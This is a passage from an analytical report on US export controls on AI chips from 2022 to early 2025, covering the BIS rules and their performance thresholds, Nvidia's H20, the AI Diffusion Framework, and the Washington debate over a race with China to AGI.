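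The organisations that BIS singled out match these reasons. It applied a stricter version of the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres, a military university whose supercomputers American officials linked to nuclear weapons work, and the surveillance companies SenseTime, Megvii and Dahua. The 28 did not include Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent, the large internet companies with the money to train frontier models. This is only modest evidence about motive, because the chip control applied to every buyer in China.

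Officials also had a legal reason to write about weapons. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government restrict Americans' work abroad when it could contribute to nuclear weapons, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or foreign military intelligence. The act grants no similar power over work that might help a rival build AGI. To justify stopping American engineers from servicing foreign machines, BIS had to connect advanced chips to weapons of mass destruction, and it did so at length. Officials may well have believed in that connection, but BIS would have had to make it whatever they privately feared most.

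Chhabra has since said that weapons modelling was more the public explanation for the controls than the main concern. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the development of language models and where it might lead had been "a big focus" when the controls came in, and that nuclear modelling was the easiest thing for people to understand. He added that weapons designers do use such chips, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect.

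Chhabra was in a position to know, but he is not a neutral witness. By the time of the interview, he was head of national security policy at Anthropic, which campaigns for strict chip controls and expects transformative AI within a few years. When the interviewer asked him directly how much the small chance of an extreme AI future had influenced policy, he talked about present-day cyberattacks and brought up 2022 only later. Even then he spoke of language models, which a person can expect to improve quickly without expecting AGI.

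The rule's 2022 design supports part of his account. Physical simulations, such as those of nuclear explosions, typically need very precise arithmetic, so BIS measured supercomputers at 64 and 32 bits. The chip test also fully counts the less precise 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic used in AI, and it adds a condition about linking chips together. The supercomputer control would have covered most of what officials needed if they had cared only about weapons simulation, but they built a much broader control around the kind of chip that trains large AI models.

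That makes AI the main target, but one reason for targeting it had nothing to do with AGI. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, the former Pentagon official says AI would drive future military operations through autonomy, faster command and better logistics. He wanted American forces to keep their advantage and never enter a fair fight.

In his ChinaTalk interview, Sullivan complained that American strategy rests on hidden assumptions about whether AGI is close, and that people do not work out how confident they are. He was talking about current policy, but his remarks suggest that his own administration had left no settled answer.

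Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that former Biden officials' objections to selling China advanced chips depend on superintelligence being near. That may be true of some of their arguments in 2026, but the case BIS made for the controls in 2022 would hold even if superintelligence never arrived.

Chhabra told ChinaTalk that a government that thinks a technology could be transformative should accept more risk to deny it to a rival. Officials accepted some risk in October 2022 by acting before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join. But they also kept the controls narrow for fear of retaliation, and they took a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the H800. Although some of this was a technical mistake, the narrowness was deliberate, and it is hard to reconcile with a firm belief that the next few years would decide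 which country dominated the world.

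## 2023 and 2024: how the idea of a race to AGI spread in Washington

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Transformer reports that key members of the Biden administration became increasingly worried about AGI afterwards. It also reports that the ideas that AGI would come soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good, became popular in policy circles. In January 2025, Axios reporters quoted by Transformer wrote that every background conversation with Biden's top officials "came back to China". That remark is about being beaten in AI generally, and Transformer does not say which officials had AGI in mind.

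People who believed in a race to AGI had plenty of access to government. They testified, gave briefings and sometimes held official posts. It is harder to show that they influenced officials, because that requires evidence that an official did something he or she would not otherwise have done. Some officials could have started worrying about AGI on their own after trying ChatGPT.

### Policy institutes and fellowships

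Jason Matheny left the White House in 2022 to run RAND, which has done research for the US armed forces since the 1940s. Transformer lists RAND, CSET and Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project among the organisations that appear to have shaped the administration's thinking. Open Philanthropy funded both RAND and CSET. Transformer also depends on the foundation's money, so it has a stake in how readers see this network.

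In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped draft Biden's October executive order on AI, including a requirement that companies tell the government when they train very large models. This is the clearest reported case of RAND's influence, because helping to write a legal text is much stronger evidence than a grant or a meeting. But it has little to do with China, since the requirement applied to American developers and was meant to warn the government about dangerous models.

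Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project continued the work of the National Security Commission on AI. Its *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025) still cited the commission's final report when it proposed that the government regularly compare American technology with that of its adversaries. The 2025 report judged that the United States led in innovation while China was strong in commercialisation. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away could share this worry about markets and industry.

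Barath Harithas's CSIS essay on export controls and AGI shows that the idea of a race to AGI had reached one of Washington's most established institutes, but he was interpreting controls that officials had already adopted.

Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico described the fellows as part of a billionaire-backed network. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention from present harms, such as biased software, to speculative catastrophes. They also suspected that strict licensing of AI would benefit the leading companies, some of which had ties to the foundation. Open Philanthropy had once given OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

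Other critics that year portrayed the 2022 chip controls themselves as the work of longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future. These critics mostly cited the careers of people such as Matheny and Saif Khan. Those careers show how a proposal could get from a think tank to the White House, but not that officials adopted it because they feared AGI. The military argument for the controls could have reached the White House the same way.

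Open Philanthropy says it gave its early grantees a great deal of freedom. Defenders of fellowships can add that Congress has few technical experts of its own and that host offices supervise their fellows. A funder can still change a debate by choosing which specialists are available, but Transformer does not name a decision on China that a fellow changed.

### Company heads before Congress

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, testified to the Senate about AI's risks over the near, medium and long term. He also asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models on his company's servers. He made this request nine months after the first chip controls, so it could have encouraged the later tightening but came too late to influence the decision to impose them.

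Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which supplies data and software to the Pentagon, described the race differently to a House subcommittee. He said China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country that best integrated new technology "into war-fighting" would win. By this account, a country could win with ordinary AI if its armed forces used it well.

Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums on AI between September and December 2023. Altman, Schmidt, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang all attended the first. In May 2024 the four senators who led the process published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI, a figure from Schmidt's commission. The senators noted that AGI had no agreed definition and asked committees to assess how likely it was and how dangerous it would be.

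Private briefings leave less of a record, and they can fail, as Altman's did in 2017 when he warned intelligence officials about China.

Many of the speakers had a commercial interest in the idea of a race. Transformer notes that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over the period Transformer covers, Scale won a $249 million defence contract and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In November 2024 OpenAI's chief lobbyist told a Washington think tank that the country faced a "compute gap", which is an argument for building the data centres OpenAI wanted.

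Fear of China could raise or lower chip companies' sales. Nvidia, for example, could sell more chips if the fear led Americans to build more data centres, but would lose Chinese customers if it led to export controls. Anthropic had no comparable Chinese sales to lose, and the controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia's opposition to the controls and Anthropic's support for them both fit their commercial interests, so neither position is good evidence of what the company's leaders privately believed about AGI.

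*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about AGI attract investment partly because nobody can check them yet. Warnings about losing a race to AGI can't be checked yet either. This is a reason to ask for better evidence, but an investor who profits from a forecast may still be right about it.

### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. Lawfare noted in a reply that he expected AGI as soon as 2027 and was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. *Summary of Situational Awareness* and the essay's chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, make the following argument.

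1. AGI will take over AI research, and machines far beyond human ability will follow about a year later.
2. Billions of automated scientists and engineers will then compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.
3. A country with a lead of one to three years could defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons.
4. China is behind but can still compete, by building faster and stealing American methods.
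5. The United States and its allies should keep a lead of about two years and use some of that time to make the technology safe.
6. Once China can see that it will lose, they should offer it a settlement.

Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War of 1991 to show that technology can decide a war. A coalition whose equipment was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. But the coalition had already built its weapons and trained soldiers to use them, whereas a country that had just created a superintelligence would at first have only designs. Iraq also had no nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner conjectures that a superintelligence could overcome one by inventing better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. He also speculates that superhuman hacking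 could work before any factory did.

In the essay, Aschenbrenner writes about what will happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and he urges Americans to plan as though it will. He does not claim that China was racing to AGI in 2024.

He also had little faith in chip controls, though he called them "incredibly prescient". He thought Chinese factories could make good enough AI chips with older machines, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance. By his figures, manufacturing accounts for less than a fifth of the price of an Nvidia GPU, and GPUs account for 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre. If manufacturing cost three times as much and nothing else changed, the data centre would cost at most about a quarter more, which a determined government could pay. He could not say how many such chips China could make, and controls on chipmaking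 equipment could still limit that number.

He thought electricity would be a tighter constraint, and in the past decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the entire United States has. He was most worried about theft, because a spy could explain a key algorithm in an hour-long call and a stolen model would save China from having to train its own. His most urgent advice was therefore to secure the laboratories and build the largest clusters in the United States.

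The essay found readers, including Ivanka Trump, who recommended it on social media in September 2024. Aschenbrenner's fund grew to more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer, with most of its investments in energy, chips and data centres. The essay's effect on policy is less clear. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach later found it more convincing about computing and energy than about politics, where most of the changes it predicted had not happened or had reversed. The government did not take over the leading laboratories, and it loosened some export controls.

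### Amodei's entente strategy

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do in medicine, economic development and government. He avoided the term AGI and wrote of "powerful AI", meaning systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which he thought could arrive as early as 2026. He expected such AI to improve health almost by default, but he saw no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy, so he thought democracies would have to bring that about themselves.

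He called his plan an "entente strategy" and credited the idea to a RAND draft. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build powerful AI quickly, and deny or delay its rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same terms than continuing to compete.

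Chip controls matter more in the entente strategy than in *Situational Awareness*, because the coalition needs them to gain its lead. The settlement is also harder for Beijing to accept. Aschenbrenner would offer China a guarantee of non-interference in its affairs in exchange for limits on dangerous technology, but by Transformer's account, the entente expects authoritarian countries to become liberal democracies. A ruling party that understood this would have good reason to resist before the coalition became too strong.

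The strategy also relies on democracies to use overwhelming power well. Amodei returned to this problem in a later essay. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that his central demand is for democracies to use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, wrote that it was gaining ground among national security, AI safety and technology specialists. It is one of the few ideas that can be traced, because the essay credits RAND, and so we know it passed from a research institute to the head of a company. The United States had already been restricting China's access to chips for two years when the essay appeared, so the essay gave an existing policy a more ambitious purpose.

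### A congressional commission calls for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended above all that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Companies building AI models, cloud services and data centres would receive multiyear government contracts. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in defence procurement, which would oblige suppliers to fill orders for it first.

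The commission had held six public hearings with 59 witnesses that year, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). The supporting chapter, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), contains a good deal of evidence that China wanted to lead in AI:

- About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models as of June 2024.
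- State-led investment in chips had passed $150 billion since 2014.
- The armed forces were buying AI for drones, surveillance and logistics.
- In 2024 the government announced an "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy.

A country could do all of this without trying to build AGI. The chapter also describes China's results as mixed. Alibaba's chairman thought Chinese companies were at least two years behind, and Baidu's chief executive complained that the country was wasting computing power on too many language models. The commission doubted that China could make as many AI chips as it needed unless it fixed the high defect rates of chips made on its older machines. On this point it was more optimistic about the controls than Aschenbrenner was.

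In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Yet Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg was then an adviser to the head of Palantir and later became an under secretary of state in the Trump administration.

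Lovely also found technical mistakes, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI as a model. The commission's definition of AGI was a more serious problem. The commission described systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A machine that only equalled people would meet the first standard but not the second, so Congress could not use the definition to tell when its project had succeeded.

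Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. Lovely argued that a commission with good evidence of a Chinese AGI programme would presumably have published it, but he did not claim that no such programme existed.

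The recommendation could be right even without that evidence. Helberg also told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. If AGI is possible and would bring such an advantage, the United States might want to build it whatever China is doing. But the case for racing to build it depends on having a rival close behind.

The proposal shows that, in the two years since ChatGPT's release, the idea had spread from essays and think tanks to an official body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The commission can only advise Congress, so the proposal does not show that Congress agreed. In February 2025 two commissioners were still making the case in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). The commission later shifted its emphasis toward industry. Its working paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) repeated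 the AGI definition but warned that China could gain an advantage by using AI in its factories, even if controls on training compute succeeded.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued against the case for a crash programme. For the sake of argument, they accepted two assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They argued that anyone who believes both should be afraid to race.

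A government that expects its rival to gain total superiority has a strong reason to attack before that happens, so racing raises the risk of war between great powers. Racing also gives competitors less time to make sure they can control what they build. Even winning the race would put enormous power in the hands of whoever controlled the system, which threatens democracy at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which both do best if neither races, and racing makes sense only for a country that expects its rival to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Governments in a trust dilemma can therefore gain a great deal from being able to check on each other.

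Aschenbrenner acknowledges much of the danger. He expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", and the two-year lead he proposes is meant to allow time for safety. But he thinks a treaty would be too unstable. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating could gain little. With AI, a country that cheated in secret could gain a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months is enough.

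The disagreement is therefore about whether a government could detect cheating in time. Aschenbrenner's own figures suggest it might, because he expects the largest training cluster to need 100 gigawatts of power, which would be very hard to hide. Detection would be much harder if better methods allowed a small cluster to do the same work, or if a country could steal a finished model.

The trap also depends on both governments believing in superintelligence. According to Aschenbrenner, China's leaders did not yet believe in it in 2024. A public American crash programme would be an effective way to persuade them.

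### China as an argument against regulation

Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted a lead over China partly so that developers would have time to be careful. Others cited competition with China to argue for fewer safety rules. In an essay against regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China, and not the West, would achieve global dominance in it.

In 2024 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. According to Transformer, the site's message to Californians was that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm invests in AI companies and had an obvious interest in sparing them the cost of testing. Amodei, who was at least as worried about China, wrote to the governor that the amended bill's benefits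 probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He said that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. His explanation is not evidence that the China argument persuaded him, though the campaign against the bill may have made a veto easier.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, disputes the claim that a country must give up safety rules to win. He argues that the claim holds only if a lead lasts, if regulation slows developers down, and if the extra speed is worth more to national security than the protection lost, and he rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he cites a measured performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. If leads disappear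 that quickly, deregulation cannot secure a lasting one, though for Aschenbrenner a lead of a few months at the right moment might be enough.

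## October 2023 to January 2025: tighter chip rules and a worldwide licensing plan

The Biden administration made three major changes to the chip controls before it left office. In October 2023 it replaced the export test that Nvidia had designed chips to get around. In December 2024 it extended the controls to the specialised memory that AI chips depend on, and in January 2025 it issued a plan to require licences for exporting the best chips to almost anywhere in the world.

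### Why the first rule leaked

The A800 and H800, which Nvidia built for China after the 2022 rule, processed data as fast as the banned chips but had slower links to other chips. In the replacement rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good as the controlled ones for training AI models.

BIS had also learned that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China that contained them, and that other chips were reaching China through third countries.

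BIS therefore extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, though it expected to approve most sales there. It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A Chinese cloud company could therefore no longer buy H100s for a data centre in Europe without a US licence.

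Chinese users could still legally rent computing power from cloud companies. One respondent to BIS's consultation had warned that they could send their work to computers in other countries, possibly even the United States. BIS replied that it shared the concern and asked cloud companies how they might check their customers, but it didn't close the gap.

The official reasons had shifted a little since 2022. BIS now singled out frontier models as dangerous because they could help design weapons of mass destruction and speed up military planning. It listed uses such as combat drones, target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattacks. BIS now stated more directly that the government wanted to limit China's ability to train large models, but the harm it described was still military. A companion rule tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October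 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023).

### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS dropped link speed from the test and judged chips by two numbers instead:

- **Total processing performance (TPP)** = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation
- **Performance density** = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the number of times, in trillions per second, that a chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Manufacturers count each multiply-and-add as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the chip's data sheet. If a chip works at several precisions, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest TPP. The die area includes only processor silicon made with newer, non-flat transistors.

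Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, and dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 19.4.

Density matters because buyers can combine small chips. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. Its manufacturer could split the design into three chips, each with a TPP of 1,600 and a third of the area. Each chip would be far below 4,800, but its density would still be 6. To get under the density limit, the manufacturer has to spread the same processing over more silicon, which makes computing power more expensive.

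The Bureau of Industry and Security set two levels of control for data-centre chips. A chip needed a licence for China, with a presumption of denial, if it had either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

For somewhat weaker chips, a seller could notify BIS 25 days ahead and ship if the government did not object. This lower level covered chips with either:

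- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Chips not meant for data centres, such as gaming chips, were exempt if their total processing performance (TPP) was below 4,800. Makers of such chips with a higher TPP could use the notification route.

### The H20

Within weeks, Nvidia had designed three new data-centre chips for China. The table shows the results of the formulas for the old and new chips, based on their reported speeds and areas.

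| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Licence |
| H100, H800 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 814 | 2.9 | Free to sell |
| L20 | about 1,910 | 609 | 3.1 | Free to sell |
| L2 | about 1,540 | 295 | 5.2 | Free to sell |

Each of the three new chips falls just below a limit. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16), slightly below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have required notification. The L20's density is just below 3.2, and the L2's TPP is just below 1,600. Nvidia kept the H20's density low by using a piece of silicon as large as the H100's but making much less of its processing power available.

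A buyer would need almost seven H20s to match the peak processing speed of one H100. But BIS had stopped counting link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 the same link speed as the H100, 900 gigabytes per second. The H20 also had more memory than the original H100 (96 gigabytes instead of 80) and could read it faster (4 terabytes per second instead of 3.35).

Fast memory matters most when a language model is answering questions. The model produces its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each token. A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read all of it in about 17.5 milliseconds, which allows up to 57 tokens per second for a single user, compared with about 48 on an H100. The H100 is faster when serving many users together, because each reading of the weights then supports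 many calculations. Even so, a chip that was poor for training could be very good for running a finished model.

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit in a way that enabled AI, she would "control it the very next day". But the H20 remained unrestricted until April 2025. The delay mattered more after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by computing for longer before it replied. A government that feared losing a race to AGI now had more reason to worry about the chips that run models, and the 2023 test measured the wrong thing for judging those chips.

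### December 2024: memory, machines and listed companies

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor and linked to it by thousands of connections. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Chinese companies such as Huawei could design their own AI processors but needed imported HBM to make them competitive.

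On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted exports of HBM to China, including HBM made in South Korea with American technology. The rule again used a density limit, this time on the speed at which a stack delivers data divided by its area. The limit of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre was low enough to cover every HBM stack then in production. The control did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 without a licence.

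The same package covered 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese toolmakers, chip factories and investors. Commerce said it wanted to stop China from making advanced chips for weapons and for AI with military uses. Reuters had reported in August that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were already stockpiling Samsung's HBM in case Washington cut off the supply.

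### The AI Diffusion Framework

On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Framework. Until then, an exporter had needed a licence only for certain countries and buyers. The Framework required one for the best AI chips everywhere, then exempted or capped sales according to the buyer's country. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* outlines three groups:

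- Eighteen allies, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, could go on buying chips with few restrictions.
- About 120 other countries faced caps. They included India, Israel, Switzerland, Poland and the Gulf states.
- China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries remained barred.

BIS capped a middle-group country's imports at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. A country that signed a security agreement with Washington could double that. Small orders did not count towards the cap. The regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) limits these orders to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

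Companies could avoid the national caps by meeting American security standards. A company headquartered in a middle-group country could then buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years. American and allied cloud companies could build data centres around the world under a single authorisation if they kept at least three-quarters of their computing power in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

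Harithas (2025) sees the caps as an admission that the government could not track every chip. With fewer spare chips worldwide, smugglers would have fewer to divert to China. He also thinks BIS meant to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier. The Framework put that frontier at 10^26 training operations, about ten times the level of GPT-4's generation.

The caps would have done this only slowly. If an H100 achieves 40 per cent of its peak speed, a common assumption, it performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A country that put its whole allowance of 50,000 in one place could therefore have trained a model at the Framework's threshold of 10^26 operations in about two months. It would have fallen behind later, as the leading companies moved to clusters several times larger.

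### The first control on model weights

The Framework also restricted the export of model weights for the first time. It covered only unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Sending them to most of the world would have required a licence. Closed models weaker than the best open ones were exempt, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better model.

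BIS used the foreign direct product rule to control model weights produced abroad. The text in AGORA treats the chips under US export controls in a foreign data centre as a factory and the model as its product. The control still applied to the model even if somebody later trained it further.

The Framework also partly closed the rental gap. Allied buyers had to certify that they would not rent out their chips to train a controlled model for a company from outside the allied group. Cloud companies were warned that if they trained such a model for a customer who then took it abroad, they might be helping that customer break the law. A Chinese company could still rent chips to train a smaller model or to run one it already had.

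### What the Framework assumed about AI progress

At the start of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS wrote that AI had improved strikingly over the previous decade and cautiously predicted that "performance improvements may continue" as developers made their models larger and more efficient. Government experts had concluded that better models would help hostile states and individuals with military operations, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and might let non-experts make chemical or biological weapons.

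None of these dangers requires AGI. But the policy's cap on chips loses its value if developers can build frontier models with far fewer chips.

Officials sounded more urgent in conversation. One told the Financial Times that American models were six to 18 months ahead of China's and that "every minute counts". TIME reported that some officials believed the first superpower to achieve AGI would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. TIME did not name the officials, but it published the report as the administration issued the rule, which makes it better evidence of their thinking than a recollection from years later.

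### Objections and replies

Nvidia accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes" and said the Framework would hand customers to China. The company had an obvious interest in selling more chips, but a country that cannot be sure of getting American chips does have a reason to support an alternative.

Greg Allen, an AI specialist at CSIS who supported the Framework, accepted that it might push buyers towards China. He told TIME that, for the time being, the alternative to American AI chips was "no AI chips". Any shift would be too slow to matter, he said, because a chipmaker needs five to ten years to turn even huge investments into advanced production.

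Allen's reply is strongest if AGI arrives within five years, because Chinese chipmakers will then be too late to help the countries that Washington turned away. If AGI takes twenty years, those countries will have had plenty of time to switch to Chinese chips, and the United States will have lost both the sales and its leverage.

Allies objected to how the Framework grouped countries. The European Commission complained that it split the EU's single market, since ten members were in the top group and 17 were not. The flat national caps also ignored population, so India had the same basic allowance as countries with a hundredth of its population. The administration answered that most ordinary orders would fall under the small-order exemption and that larger buyers could qualify for more by improving their security. These provisions helped companies that could afford to comply, but friendly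 governments still depended on Washington's approval.

Another worry was enforcement. BIS was a small agency that already struggled to trace smuggled chips, and the Framework would have required it to monitor data centres on every continent. Harithas's reading partly answers this worry, because limiting the total supply takes less detective work than searching for each diverted chip, but BIS would still have had to keep accurate counts for about 120 countries.

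Supporters included the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* argued that compute was the most promising way to steer AI power towards the United States and its partners. The institute expected countries with the best models, and the capacity to use them widely, to gain a significant strategic edge, a weaker claim than saying they would gain permanent dominance.

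BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Framework, which left the decision to Trump. Allen thought the new administration would probably find the policy appealing. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), likewise expected the concerns behind it to outlast Biden's presidency. But shortly before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the Framework and told its officials not to enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS said it would publish a formal notice of the withdrawal and later issue a replacement rule.

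### Security and electricity at home

The administration also tried to speed up American AI development. In a National Security Memorandum signed on 24 October 2024, Biden told agencies to attract foreign AI specialists, speed up the construction of data centres, and use advanced AI in defence and intelligence. He also directed the intelligence agencies to help protect American developers and their supply chain from foreign spies, since a stolen model would undo much of what the chip controls achieved.

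The memorandum described a shift towards increasingly general-purpose systems that needed large amounts of compute. It called for the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. An accompanying framework required human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. These precautions are hard to reconcile with a policy of racing regardless of the risks, though they fit the view that a country needs a lead to be careful.

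On 14 January 2025, the day after the Framework, Biden ordered the Departments of Defense and Energy each to find at least three federal sites for large AI data centres. Private companies would lease the land, pay for construction, and supply enough new clean power to match their use. Biden wanted the sites fully running by the end of 2027. In the order, he argued that building in the United States would keep powerful future systems away from adversaries and prevent the country from depending on foreign data centres. The Framework's requirement that American companies keep half their computing power at home served the same purpose.

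### What the outgoing officials believed

Jake Sullivan telephoned two Axios reporters three days before he left office. According to their account, *Behind the Curtain*, he warned that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or the United States prevailed. He said he was "not an AI doomer", but he worried about widely available weapons, lost jobs and misinformation. He thought the government would need a new relationship with the companies building AI, and he wanted Trump to work with Xi Jinping on global rules for the technology.

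This is much stronger than anything in Sullivan's 2022 speech on chips. But the most dramatic passages, including a comparison that makes the Manhattan Project seem tiny, are the reporters' own summary. Axios also attributed the chip controls to senior officials' private preoccupation with China, but those conversations are better evidence of what officials thought in January 2025 than in October 2022.

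Ben Buchanan, who had become the White House's special adviser on AI, spoke more directly about AGI. In March 2025, about six weeks after leaving government, he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that he disliked the term but expected systems that fit it to arrive within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He was less sure about the strictest definition, a machine that can do almost any mental task a person can. He said he based his view on "trend lines" he had seen in the White House, and that AGI would bring profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities.

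Buchanan's account shows that at least one official close to the policy expected something like AGI soon, which makes an AGI motive for the Framework plausible. But the officials who approved the plan may not have agreed with him, and they might have approved it even if they had expected slower progress.

In December 2024, however, Raimondo told the Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". She described export controls as speed bumps and said the United States would win by innovating faster, helped by the billions of dollars Congress had approved for domestic chip factories. Three weeks later BIS, which reported to her, published the most ambitious chip controls it had ever written. Her statement and the new rules are compatible if the controls were meant to buy time. A delay of a year or two would be extremely valuable to someone with Buchanan's expectations,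 while someone who expected a long industrial contest would have more reason to worry about losing customers.

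## Early 2025: what DeepSeek did to the argument

Supporters of the chip controls assumed that a developer without the best chips would fall behind. In the weeks before and after Biden's officials issued the AI Diffusion Framework, the Chinese company DeepSeek published two models that seemed to contradict this. It released V3, a general-purpose language model, on 26 December 2024. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, it released R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Anyone could download both models.

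A week later DeepSeek's chatbot was at the top of Apple's App Store, NBC DFW reported, and Nvidia's share price had dropped about 17 per cent. Investors worried that if good AI needed so few chips, Nvidia would sell fewer of them. In Washington, people asked whether the controls had failed.

### The models and their chips

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, because DeepSeek split much of the model into parts, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a thirtieth of the level at which the Framework's control on model weights began.

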